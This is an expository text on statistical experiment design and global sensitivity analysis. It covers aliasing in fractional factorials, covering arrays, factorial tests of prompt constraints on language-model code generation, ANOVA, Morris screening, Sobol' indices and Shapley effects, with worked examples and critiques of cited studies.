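### What a half-fraction mixes together

Suppose the team adds a third factor, a line saying that the task is urgent. The full design now needs eight runs, but the team can do only four. Call the factors A (JSON), B (persona) and C (urgency), and code each as −1 when absent and +1 when present. The team can run the four combinations of A and B and set C equal to A times B in each run.

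Suppose also that the urgency line has no effect at all. The pass rates are then the same as before:

| A: JSON | B: persona | C = AB: urgency | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 80% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 79% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 81% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 68% |

The estimated main effect of urgency is (80 + 68)/2 − (79 + 81)/2 = −6. The team would conclude that the urgency line lowers the score by six points, but the whole difference comes from the interaction between JSON and the persona. The column for urgency (C) is identical to the column for that interaction (AB), so the calculation returns the sum of the two effects, a problem called aliasing. The same design aliases A with BC and B with AC.

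In the four runs left out, C equals −AB, so the estimate for urgency is the main effect minus the interaction, or +6. Averaging the two estimates, −6 and +6, gives 0, the true effect of urgency. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives the interaction, −6. Box and Hunter recommend fractions partly because a tester can run one, look for ambiguities and then choose further runs to resolve them.

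An example in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, shows how large the error can be. In a full design with three factors and eight runs, the main effect of the second factor is 1.5. The handbook gets 16 from four of the runs and says the other four would give similar estimates, but for this factor they give −13. The estimates differ because each half-fraction aliases the second factor's main effect with the interaction between the first and third factors, which is −14.5.

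Repeating the same runs does not remove aliasing. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model. These are training choices rather than inputs to a finished system, but the same statistics apply. The experiment used 16 of the 32 possible combinations and trained each one twice from different random starts. The repeats showed that the noise between training runs was about a sixth of the initial estimate, so several small effects became detectable. But each two-way interaction was still mixed with a three-way interaction. The study also shows why averaging over combinations is useful. One change reduced the model's error when added alone to the baseline, but had almost no average effect across the 16 combinations.

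### Resolution

The resolution of a fractional design, written as a Roman numeral, describes which effects it mixes. Box and Hunter define the three common types:

- A resolution III design separates main effects from one another but aliases them with two-way interactions.
- A resolution IV design also separates main effects from two-way interactions but aliases some two-way interactions with one another.
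- A resolution V design separates all main effects and two-way interactions, but aliases two-way interactions with three-way ones.

A tester can work out the resolution from the rule that created the extra columns. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I, so multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives I = ABC. The resolution is the number of letters in the shortest such product, so this half-fraction has resolution III. With several rules, the tester must also multiply their products together and count the letters in the results. Sengupta's 16-run design uses a single rule whose product contains all five factors, so it has resolution V.

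NIST's table of standard designs shows what each level of protection costs:

| Two-level factors | Full design | At least resolution V | At least resolution IV | At least resolution III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 runs | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 128 runs | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 runs | 128 | 32 | 16 |

Resolution III designs suit screening, which means finding a few important factors among many. If only two factors matter, a suitable fraction contains all four combinations of them, whichever two they are. Box and Hunter show this for four factors in eight runs, which include every combination of any three of the factors. Resolution III designs are riskiest when interactions are large and main effects are small, as in the example with JSON and the persona.

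Testing prompts sometimes requires a different kind of fractional design. *TCARD* (2026) describes a screening test of 15 optional prompt components, such as a role, worked examples or an instruction to check the answer. Every prompt contained exactly three components, whereas a standard two-level design would include each component in half of the runs and so put seven or eight in a typical prompt. There are 455 possible three-component prompts, and the experimenters ran 21 of them on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the same 200 mathematics problems each time. Each prompt contains three pairs of components, so 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The components in at least 42 pairs therefore never appeared together, and the test cannot show whether those pairs interact.

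A full factorial design is still practical when there are few components. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into positions, lists the possible texts for each position, runs every combination and fits a regression to the results. The number of prompts is the product of the number of choices at each position, so four positions with three choices each would give 81 prompts.

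### Covering arrays

Software testers often care more about whether any combination of inputs breaks a program than about the average size of each effect, so they use covering arrays. A covering array for pairs is a set of runs in which, for any two factors, every combination of their levels occurs at least once.

Four on–off switches, for instance, need only five runs to cover every pair of settings, instead of the 16 needed to cover every combination. One run has all four switches off, and each of the other four has a different switch off and the rest on. For any two switches, these runs include both on, both off, and each one on without the other. The reduction grows quickly with more factors. The reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing* states that as few as 45 tests can cover all pairs for 20 factors with five values each. Running every combination would take about 95 trillion tests.

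According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, most software faults come from interactions between relatively few parameters, and the method relies on this observation. If a particular pair of settings always crashes the program, a covering array for pairs will trigger the crash.

A covering array may not identify the cause of a failure. In the five-run array, only the first run has two or more switches off. If it fails, any of six pairs could be responsible, or a larger combination. The array also can't generally be used to estimate main effects or interactions, because it guarantees that each pair of settings occurs but not that the other factors are balanced around that pair.

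Covering arrays are better suited to crashes than to gradual declines. If two instructions together cause a language model to give a faulty answer 20% of the time, a single run with both will miss the problem four times in five. A tester would need to repeat each run and define failure clearly. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* describes tools that accept constraints and leave out physically impossible combinations, which gives covering arrays a practical advantage over standard fractions.

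### Combined instructions for writing code

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, ran a full factorial test of the kind in the example above. They used three factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Output format | No requirement, JSON, or XML (another structured text format) |
| Persona | None, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience |
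| Urgency | None, a request for care and accuracy, or an emergency with a threat of job loss |

This gives 27 prompts for each problem. Five OpenAI models each answered every prompt once for each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval+, a public test set, which makes 22,140 runs. An answer passed if its code passed all the tests for that problem.

OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and o3-mini and the GPT-4.1 family in early 2025. The results are a useful example of an interaction in a real system, but these models are too old to show how current models behave.

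Jadhav and colleagues predicted the pass rate for each prompt with all three kinds of constraint by adding the three separate changes to the baseline rate. They then subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. For GPT-4o-mini, all eight such prompts did worse than predicted, by 7.6 points on average. The largest difference, −12.2 points, came from the prompt combining JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The average difference was −4.2 points for GPT-4o, +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1.

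The −12.2 is the difference in percentage points between the observed and predicted pass rates, not a fall from the baseline. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.2% of the problems with these three constraints, but the prediction was 85.4% because JSON and urgency each raised the pass rate when used alone. Those gains disappeared in the combination, which solved one problem fewer out of 164 than the 73.8% solved with no constraints.

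The same data show that a main effect can have the opposite sign from a one-at-a-time effect. For GPT-4o-mini, adding JSON to the plain prompt raised the pass rate from 73.8% to 79.3%. But averaged over all personas and urgency levels, requiring JSON lowered the rate from 78.1% without a format requirement to 75.4%. Testers relying on these two measures would give opposite advice about using JSON with this model.

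Jadhav and colleagues call their measure a three-way interaction, but it is the whole departure from additivity. It includes the three two-way interactions as well as the three-way one. In the invented example, the urgency line has no effect, so a prompt with JSON, the persona and urgency also scores 68%. Their formula would give 68 − (80 − 1 + 1 + 0) = −12, although only JSON and the persona interact. To isolate a three-way interaction, a tester also needs the prompts with two constraints. Writing Y for a pass rate, with subscripts for the constraints present, the calculation is:

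Y_ABC − Y_AB − Y_AC − Y_BC + Y_A + Y_B + Y_C − Y_none

For the invented example, this is 68 − 68 − 79 − 81 + 79 + 81 + 80 − 80 = 0. The study's 27 prompts include all the conditions needed for this calculation, but its published measure does not use the conditions with two constraints.

### How much of the departure could be chance

A pass rate near 80% on 164 problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or 3.1 percentage points, which measures how much the rate would vary between different sets of 164 similar problems. The departure from additivity equals the rate for the combined prompt, minus the three single-constraint rates, plus twice the baseline rate. Its standard error is larger because it combines five pass rates. If their errors were independent, it would be √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) × 3.1, or 8.8 points.

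The errors partly cancel because every prompt uses the same problems, and a hard problem tends to be hard under all of them. The study's paired comparisons allow a rough estimate of how strongly results are correlated between prompts. GPT-4o-mini solved 16 more problems with extreme urgency alone than with the combination of JSON, expert and moderate urgency. The published odds ratio of 3.67 implies that it solved 22 problems only under the first prompt and 6 only under the second. This comparison and a similar one imply a correlation of about 0.55, which would reduce the standard error of the departure to about 6 points.

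The departure of −12.2 is then about two standard errors from zero. It is also the largest of the 32 the study calculated, eight for each of four models. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. The agreement among the eight prompts for GPT-4o-mini is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same baseline enters every calculation twice. If that baseline were two points too low, all eight departures would be four points too negative. By the same rough method, their average of −7.6 has a standard error of about 5 points. The true standard error may be somewhat smaller, since the correlation comes from pairs of prompts that included extreme cases.

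Jadhav and colleagues reported significance tests, but these compared pairs of prompts rather than testing the interactions. The clearest result for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.004) came from comparing the best single-constraint prompt with the worst triple combination, and choosing extremes exaggerates significance. Comparing JSON alone with the same combination gave p = 0.076, and either difference could arise without any interaction.

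Testing more problems would reduce this uncertainty. Collecting repeated answers to the same problem reduces the uncertainty caused by randomness in the model's responses. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026), for example, collected eight responses to each prompt in a factorial test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Jadhav and colleagues set four of the models to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of that randomness but not the error from the choice of problems.

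Even if the departures are real, their cause is uncertain. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and if two instructions fix some of the same problems, their combined gain will be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The additive prediction for GPT-4o reached 94.5% for some XML prompts, while the model's best result on any prompt was 87.8%. Overlapping gains could explain a shortfall there without the instructions interfering with each other. Overlap is a poorer explanation for GPT-4o-mini's JSON prompts, where the combination scored below JSON alone. The models' answers were also limited to 512 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and longer, more careful code in JSON might have exceeded that limit.

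Jadhav and colleagues excluded o3-mini from the interaction analysis because adding the gains from three single constraints would predict a pass rate above 100%. The model solved 59.8% of problems with the plain prompt, and each constraint alone raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points, so the predicted rate would be at least 119.8%.

The paper concludes that the weakness depends on a model's architecture or training rather than its size, because both GPT-4.1 models avoided it. That is possible, but the comparison covers only two model families, both from one company. The GPT-4.1 models also had higher baselines, of 87.2% and 89.6%, and gained less from single constraints, so they had less improvement to lose when the constraints were combined.

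### Dividing variation among factors

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, divides the total variation in a factorial test's results among the main effects and interactions. In the invented two-by-two table, the average pass rate is 77%. The four cells differ from it by +3, +4, +2 and −9 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 110. The main effect of JSON moves each cell by 3.5 points up or down, so it accounts for 4 × 3.5² = 49. The persona accounts for 4 × 2.5² = 25, and the interaction for 4 × 3² = 36. These three amounts add up to 110, so their shares are about 45%, 23% and 33%. The variance indices in the next section extend this division to inputs that vary over a whole distribution.

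More data also leaves a residual, the variation that the chosen effects do not explain. A standard significance test compares the variation due to an effect with the residual and assumes that errors in different results are independent.

Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, used ANOVA to study how general-purpose models read microscope slides. A digitised slide is too large for such a model, so testers give it small square patches. The study varied four factors:

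- whether the model saw all the patches together, or judged each one separately and took a majority vote;
- the size of the patches, from 224 to 1,024 pixels across;
- the magnification, at 5, 10 or 20 times;
- the number of patches, at 10, 20 or 30.

With four patch sizes, this makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 configurations. Weihrauch and colleagues first ran all of them with GPT-5 on 100 slides, 20 from each of five sets of questions. Showing the patches together seemed to help most consistently. They confirmed this on the full set of 934 questions, where it raised accuracy by 2.1 to 12.5 points with the other three factors set to values from earlier studies. They then kept the patches together and ran the remaining 36 configurations on all the questions.

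In this larger test, patch size and magnification explained the most variation, mostly through their main effects. Their interaction explained more than 5% of the variation in only three of the five sets (7%, 7% and 14%). Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of patch size divided by magnification and multiplied by the number of patches. A logarithm turns multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so patch size and magnification can have additive effects on accuracy even though the area of tissue in a patch depends on both together.

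The residual share was 12% for identifying organs, 20% for identifying cancer types and 80% for grading prostate cancer. Weihrauch and colleagues attribute the last figure to the difficulty of the task. However, their analysis used one accuracy figure per configuration and allowed only for two-way interactions, so the residual in the 36-configuration test is an inseparable mix of noise and the three-way interaction. The shares for each task always add up to 100%, so the residual share can be large even when the total variation is small.

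They estimated shares with omega squared, a measure that subtracts the variation an effect would be expected to show by chance:

ω² = (SS_effect − df_effect × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

Here SS is a sum of squares like those above, df is the number of independent comparisons within the effect, and MS_error is the residual sum of squares divided by its own df. A negative result counts as zero.

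They did not use ANOVA as a significance test because their results were not independent. Every configuration used the same slides, so an unusually hard slide affected all of them, and the majority votes for 10 and 20 patches reused answers from the 30-patch run. They therefore treated the first stage as a source of hypotheses and required effects to appear again in new data. They chose one compromise configuration, with large patches at medium magnification shown together, and tested it on 185 slides from another collection. Compared with small patches at high magnification, also shown together, it raised accuracy by 3.8 points for GPT-5, 7.2 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 23.4 for Gemini 3 Flash. This supports the configuration better than a p-value from dependent results would have.

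GPT-5 scored 15.1% on cancer types with the procedure from earlier studies and 39.5% with the compromise configuration. Earlier comparisons tested general-purpose models with only one or two input settings, so they may have exaggerated the advantage of specialised models.

### Designed images and the limits of eight runs

Image models are harder to test this way because photographs do not come with separate controls for lighting, angle or background. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes generating artificial images in which a program sets each factor independently. The tester runs the model on these images and uses ANOVA to find which factors affect its errors.

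To reduce the number of images needed, Sarkar recommends a fractional design, and claims that eight runs can test five two-level factors at resolution IV, with main effects free from aliasing. This contradicts standard theory. The paper's supplement sets D = AB and E = AC, so I = ABD and I = ACE. The shortest product equal to I has three letters, so the design is resolution III, as NIST's table also lists it. The main effect of D is aliased with the AB interaction, and that of E with the AC interaction. If a model failed only when dim light coincided with a cluttered background, someone reading the results could wrongly attribute the failures to the camera angle.

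No choice of rules for D and E gives a resolution IV design in eight runs, because eight runs give only seven separate columns for effects. A resolution IV design for five factors would need five columns for the main effects and at least four more for the interactions of any one factor with the others. Sixteen runs are enough for resolution V, so a tester who needs clear main effects for five factors should use sixteen.

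Sarkar's experiments used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images rather than the eight-run design, so the error does not invalidate the reported results, but the results also provide no evidence that eight images would be enough.

The larger experiment used simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts. Sarkar trained a model on images in which each shape appeared only in its own horizontal section of the picture and at only 5 of 40 possible angles, so the model could learn to use position as a shortcut for shape. The audit tested each factor separately with F, the variation between the levels of a factor divided by the variation within them. Angle had an F of 45.9, but horizontal position, the planted shortcut, had only 2.1. Size had a higher F than position, at 5.8, although Sarkar had planted no fault there.

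Position probably scored low because its effect depends on the shape, an interaction that a test of main effects mostly misses. A model that uses position as a shortcut does well when a shape is in its usual place and badly when it is elsewhere. Each position is the usual place for one shape but not the other two, so the average error is similar everywhere. With 5,000 images, the small remaining effect was still statistically significant, but a smaller test could easily have missed it. Sarkar acknowledges that strong interactions may require analyzing several factors together.

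The method also depends on the image generator changing only the factor the tester intended. In another experiment, Sarkar made a generator in which changing the drawing style also changed the object's size. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester who did not know about the fault would have overestimated the model's sensitivity to style.

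## How do global methods divide output variation among inputs?

The best-known global methods extend analysis of variance to factors that vary over their whole range, and assign each factor a share of the output variance. Estimating these shares accurately can take tens of thousands of runs, so testers with many factors often begin with a screening method that needs far fewer.

### Screening with the Morris method

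In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed making one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Rescale each factor so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and allow only a few equally spaced values. A common choice is four values and a fixed step Δ of 2/3.
2. Pick a random point on this grid and run the system.
3. Move one factor by Δ, up or down as the range allows, and run the system again.
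4. Leave that change in place and move another factor, until every factor has moved once.
5. Repeat the whole path from r random starting points, with the factors in random order.

With k inputs, each path takes k + 1 runs, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. Each step along a path gives one elementary effect, which is the finite difference for that step.

Take the function f = X1 + X2·X3, where each input runs from −1 to 1. The four grid values are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and a step of 2/3 of the range is a move of 4/3. One path might look like this:

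| Run | X1 | X2 | X3 | Output | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 | −4/3 | |
| 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −8/9 | X2: 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | X1: 2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | X3: 2/3 |

In the last run X3 moves down, so the divisor is −2/3.

Over r paths, the tester collects r elementary effects for each factor. Their mean absolute value, μ*, measures the factor's overall influence. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how much that influence varies across the input space. In this function X1 always has an effect of 2, so its μ* is 2 and its σ is 0. The effect of X2 is twice the current value of X3, so it is −2, −2/3, 2/3 or 2 with equal probability. X2 therefore has a μ* of 1.33 and a σ of 1.49, as does X3. The plain mean of X2's effects is zero because the positive and negative ones cancel, which is why testers now use absolute values.

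*Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) describes three possible classifications for a factor: negligible, linear and additive, or non-linear or interacting. A low μ* indicates a negligible factor, and a high μ* with a low σ indicates a linear and additive one. A high σ can indicate either non-linearity or interaction. In the loan model, the debt ratio interacts with nothing, but the slope of its effect changes at 40%. On a four-value grid, its elementary effects are 5 or 30 points, depending on the starting value, so its σ is 12.5. A strong interaction could produce the same σ. The method also doesn't show which factors interact, and μ* is not a share of the variance.

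The main advantage of the elementary effects method is that it needs few runs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) tested a physiology simulator with seven inputs, using 20 paths of eight runs each, or 160 runs per condition. The analysis discarded an elementary effect if either of its two runs had raised a fault flag. Most runs in a path contribute to two effects, so a single faulty run usually eliminates both.

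Testers often use the Morris method to eliminate factors and then apply a more precise method to the rest, as *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) explains. A variation called radial design makes this easier. The tester returns to the starting point after each change instead of continuing along a path, so each starting point gives an ordinary one-at-a-time test. According to *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011), this design improves the Morris method. Testers can also use the same runs to estimate total indices, so they can start with a few points and add more if the results justify it.

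### Dividing the variance

Suppose the k inputs are independent random variables. The tester can then write the output Y as a constant plus main effects, two-way interactions and so on:

Y = f_0 + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_1…k(X_1, …, X_k)

The terms come from averages of the output:

- f_0 = E[Y], the overall average
- f_i(X_i) = E[Y | X_i] − f_0
- f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j) − f_0

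Here E[Y | X_i] is the average output for a given value of X_i while all the other inputs vary. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern.

Every term after f_0 has an average of zero. An interaction term also averages to zero if one of its inputs stays fixed while the others vary. Since the inputs are independent, the product of any two different terms therefore has an average of zero. As Francom and Nachtsheim set out, the tester can now square both sides, subtract f_0² and take averages. The products of different terms disappear, which leaves a sum of variances:

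Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_1…k

Dividing by Var(Y) gives the Sobol’ indices. The first-order index S_i uses only the main effect of factor i, while the total index T_i adds up every term that includes factor i:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index of X_i is the share of output variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester learned the value of X_i. The input with the largest first-order index is therefore the one most worth measuring. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the tester knew X_~i, which stands for all the inputs except X_i. If the total index is zero, the tester can fix X_i at any value in its range without changing the output. A first-order index of zero doesn't justify this, because X_i may still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

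If the loan model's three inputs are independent and uniform over the ranges in the training data, the debt ratio contributes 37.3 to the variance of predicted risk, employment 5.3 and age 0.4, or about 87%, 12% and 1% of the total. Each input's first-order and total indices are equal because the effects add. The debt ratio's lead over employment is wider here than in the earlier comparison of 20 points with 8 because variance depends on squared differences.

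### Estimating the indices from two matrices

The tester usually can't calculate these averages exactly, and estimates them from random inputs instead. Yeste, Melsen and colleagues, in *Technical note*, give a common scheme. It starts with two independent random matrices, A and B, each with N rows and a column for each input. Every row is a complete input. For each factor i, the tester also makes a hybrid matrix A_B(i), which is a copy of A with column i taken from B. Writing f(A)_v for the output from row v of A, the estimates are:

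S_i ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)_v · [f(A_B(i))_v − f(A)_v] / Var(Y)

T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A)_v − f(A_B(i))_v]² / Var(Y)

Matching rows of A and A_B(i) differ only in factor i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance, so the formula for T_i estimates the variance that factor i causes while the others stay fixed. Matching rows of B and A_B(i) share only factor i, so their outputs are correlated only through that factor's main effect, which the formula for S_i estimates.

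For example, suppose a row of A is (0.2, 0.5, −0.4) and the matching row of B is (−0.6, −0.8, 0.9). For f = X1 + X2·X3, the row of A gives 0. Replacing X2 with its value from B gives 0.2 + (−0.8)(−0.4) = 0.52, so this row contributes 0.52²/2 = 0.135 to the average for X2. Over many rows, that average approaches 1/9.

The scheme takes N runs for A, N for B and N for each of the k hybrids, or N(k + 2) in total. Yeste and colleagues consider Jansen's 1999 formula for T_i the best available, but note that better estimators now exist for S_i.

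The estimates contain sampling error. In this example the total index of X2 is 0.25. If the variance of Y is known, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.014 with N = 1,000 and 0.08 with N = 32. The first-order index of X2 is zero, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 with N = 1,000. About half of such estimates will be negative, although a true index never is.

With ten inputs, the methods so far compare as follows:

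| Method | Runs for k = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time test, one change per factor | 11 | Effects from one baseline |
| Morris, 20 paths | 220 | A ranking and a rough screening |
| Full two-level factorial | 1,024 | Main effects and interactions between two levels |
| Two matrices, N = 1,000 | 12,000 | First-order and total indices |
| Two matrices, N = 10,000 | 120,000 | The same indices with about a third of the sampling error |

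### A wider range can reverse the ranking

The variance of a uniform input is the square of its range divided by 12, so an input that runs from −1 to 1 has a variance of 1/3. The variance of X2·X3 is the product of the two separate variances, because the inputs are independent and average zero. The table shows what happens to f = X1 + X2·X3 when only the range of X2 changes:

| | X2 from −1 to 1 | X2 from −3 to 3 |
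|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Variance of X2·X3 | 1/9 | 1 |
| Variance of Y | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| First-order indices of X1, X2, X3 | 3/4, 0, 0 | 1/4, 0, 0 |
| Total indices of X1, X2, X3 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 |

X1 has the largest total index with the narrow range and the smallest with the wide range, although the function is the same. The total index of X3 triples even though its range did not change, because the wider range of X2 amplifies its effect. A tester who used only first-order indices would rank X1 first in both cases and conclude that X2 and X3 have no influence.

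Shifting a range can turn part of an interaction into a main effect. If X2 runs from −1 to 1 and X3 from 0 to 2, X3 averages 1, so raising X2 raises the output on average. The first-order index of X2 rises from 0 to 3/7. When the factors are image rotation or brightness, the tester often has to choose the ranges by judgement, and the ranking of the inputs may depend on that choice.

### What variance leaves out

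Variance gives no special weight to extreme outputs. Suppose an output is the sum of two independent inputs. The first is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is 10 once in a hundred runs on average and 0 otherwise. Their variances are 1 and 0.99, so each has an index of about one half, but only the second can push the output above 5. A tester who cares about outputs that large can record whether each output exceeds 5 and analyse the variance of that result instead. The second input would then have an index of 1.

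The indices also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Replacing X1 with −X1 in the example reverses its effect on the output but leaves every index the same. The main-effect curves f_i(X_i) show this direction, so it's useful to plot them with the indices.

Other global measures avoid relying on the output's variance. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, describe the first two of these:

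- Derivative-based measures average the squared slope (∂f/∂x_i)² over the input space. A low value indicates a factor with little influence, but the method fails on decision trees, as gradients do.
- Distribution-based measures compare the whole distribution of the output with its distribution when one factor is fixed. The delta index is half the average area between the two density curves, and lies between 0 and 1. It can detect changes that leave the average output the same, but rare extremes still count for little because they occupy a small area.
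- Kernel dependence measures test whether runs with similar values of a factor also tend to have similar outputs. With a suitable definition of similarity, the measure is zero only if the factor and the output are statistically independent.

### When the output is random

If a system can return different outputs for the same input, the tester can treat the random seed, the number that determines its random choices, as another input. The seed's total index is the share of variance that would remain if the tester knew the value of every other input. Seeds are only labels, so seed 7 is no closer to seed 8 than to seed 900, and a curve of output against seed would be meaningless.

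The two-matrix scheme then needs an extra column for the seed, and the seed must stay the same when another factor changes. Testers often can't control the seed of a language model that runs on a company's servers. If every run gets a new seed, the difference between f(A) and f(A_B(i)) includes random variation as well as the effect of factor i.

Suppose random noise with a variance of 1/9 is added to X1 + X2·X3, with all three inputs running from −1 to 1. The true total index of X2 is now 0.2, but the formula gives 0.4, and it gives 0.2 for a factor that has no effect. To correct this, the tester can run each row of A twice. Half the average squared difference between the repeats, divided by Var(Y), estimates the share of variance due to chance. Subtracting this share from each estimated total index leaves the factor's influence on the average output. The first-order estimate needs no correction,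 because the runs for B and A_B(i) have independent seeds. Noise also inflates μ* in the Morris method, because it makes absolute differences larger.

### Shapley effects for dependent inputs

The variance decomposition requires independent inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that with dependent inputs, Sobol’ indices no longer separate individual effects from interactions. For example, suppose f = X1 + X2, where the inputs are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each input has a first-order index of 0.9, because knowing one also reveals much about the other, and the two indices add up to 1.8. Each has a total index of 0.1, because little uncertainty remains about an input once the other is known.

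Shapley effects, which come from a rule in game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members, always add up to 1. Imagine that the tester learns the inputs one at a time, in random order, and records how much of the output variance each new input explains. An input's Shapley effect is its average contribution over all possible orders:

Sh_i = (1/k) Σ [v(u ∪ i) − v(u)] / C(k − 1, |u|)

The sum covers every set u of inputs that excludes i, |u| is the number of inputs in the set, and C is the number of such sets of that size. The value v(u) is Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y), the share of variance that the inputs in u explain together. In the correlated example, each input gets one half. With independent inputs, the rule splits the variance from each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the first version of X1 + X2·X3, the Shapley effects are therefore 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

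A Shapley effect can be positive for an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model is f = X1, and X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X1 but doesn't enter the model. X2 alone explains 64% of the variance, but adds nothing if X1 is already known. Its Shapley effect is (0.64 + 0)/2 = 0.32, and X1 gets 0.68. This split is reasonable for finding which inputs carry information about the output, but misleading for finding which inputs the model uses.

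Shapley effects are also harder to estimate. With ten inputs, there are 1,024 sets to consider. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) reduces the number of runs to (k + 1)N by sampling random orders of the inputs. If the inputs are dependent, though, the tester has to draw some of them conditionally on the values of others, which requires a model of how they vary together. SHAP, a related method popular in machine learning, divides a single prediction, rather than the variance, among the inputs.

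### Using an emulator to save runs

When each run takes a long time, a tester can calculate the indices from an emulator (or surrogate model). Francom and Nachtsheim did this for a model of how metals respond to load, with ten inputs. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave first-order and total indices that matched those FAST gave with two million runs. FAST varies each input at its own frequency and detects those frequencies in the output. With about 1,000 runs, FAST was unreliable and a two-matrix method had large uncertainty. FAST became more accurate than the emulator only after tens of thousands of runs. These results come from one model, and an emulator may do worse on a function with sudden jumps.

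Yeste and colleagues used machine-learning models as emulators for three river-flow models with 5, 9 and 13 inputs. The output was a score for how well the simulated flow matched observations. They trained each emulator on 10,000 runs, whereas the two-matrix calculation for the largest model took 150,000 runs (10,000 × 15).

A tester can estimate total indices from permutation importance, a common measure in machine learning. The tester shuffles one input's column and records how much the mean squared error rises. If the inputs are independent and the model reproduces the target exactly, this rise equals 2 · Var(Y) · T_i, where T_i is the input's total index. This equality may not hold when the model predicts real outcomes imperfectly.

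With random forests and neural networks as emulators, permutation importance closely reproduced the ranking and relative size of the total indices. For the catchment presented in detail, these emulators explained at least 98.7% of the variation in the original output. A linear emulator explained only 26.3% for the model with 13 inputs, and gave that model's main inputs the wrong relative importance. These percentages measure fit to the training runs, which is a weak check by itself because shuffling a column creates new inputs on which the emulator may be less accurate. Agreement with the directly calculated indices is better evidence. A tester who uses an emulator to avoid calculating those indices won't have that evidence, but checking the emulator on extra runs of the original system would help.

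### Neural networks and images

The standard methods work well on a small neural network. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, analysed a network that predicts diabetes from eight inputs. They used up to 65,536 quasi-random points, which cover the input space more evenly than random ones. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. A network retrained on these three and insulin was about 80% accurate on 200 test cases, compared with 82.5% for the original. A network trained on the other four inputs was about 69% accurate. With 200 cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is 2.8 percentage points, so the test is too small to show whether removing four inputs reduced accuracy. Retraining measures how useful the inputs are for predicting diabetes, not how the original network responds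 to them.

Miao and Matveev consider Sobol’ indices practically impossible to calculate for large image networks. If each of the 150,000 values in a small colour image were a factor, the two-matrix scheme would need about 150 million runs with N = 1,000. But the factors don't have to be individual pixel values.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, varied properties of the whole image instead. They tested a network that classifies defects in welds, using 1,000 altered versions of one photograph. Brightness varied from zero to twice the original, rotation by up to 30 degrees either way, and tilt by up to 20 degrees either way. They fitted a polynomial emulator to the results, with the logarithm of the predicted odds as the output. The variance shares were:

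| Effect | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.370 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.110 |
| Tilt and brightness | 0.162 |
| Tilt and rotation | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

Adding the interactions gives total indices of 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. The paper's text gives 0.03 as the influence of brightness and of rotation, but its table lists 0.03 as the interaction between the two. The emulator had a relative error of 0.057, so the larger differences are probably reliable for this photograph. Bahr and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to other images, and other ranges could change the ranking.

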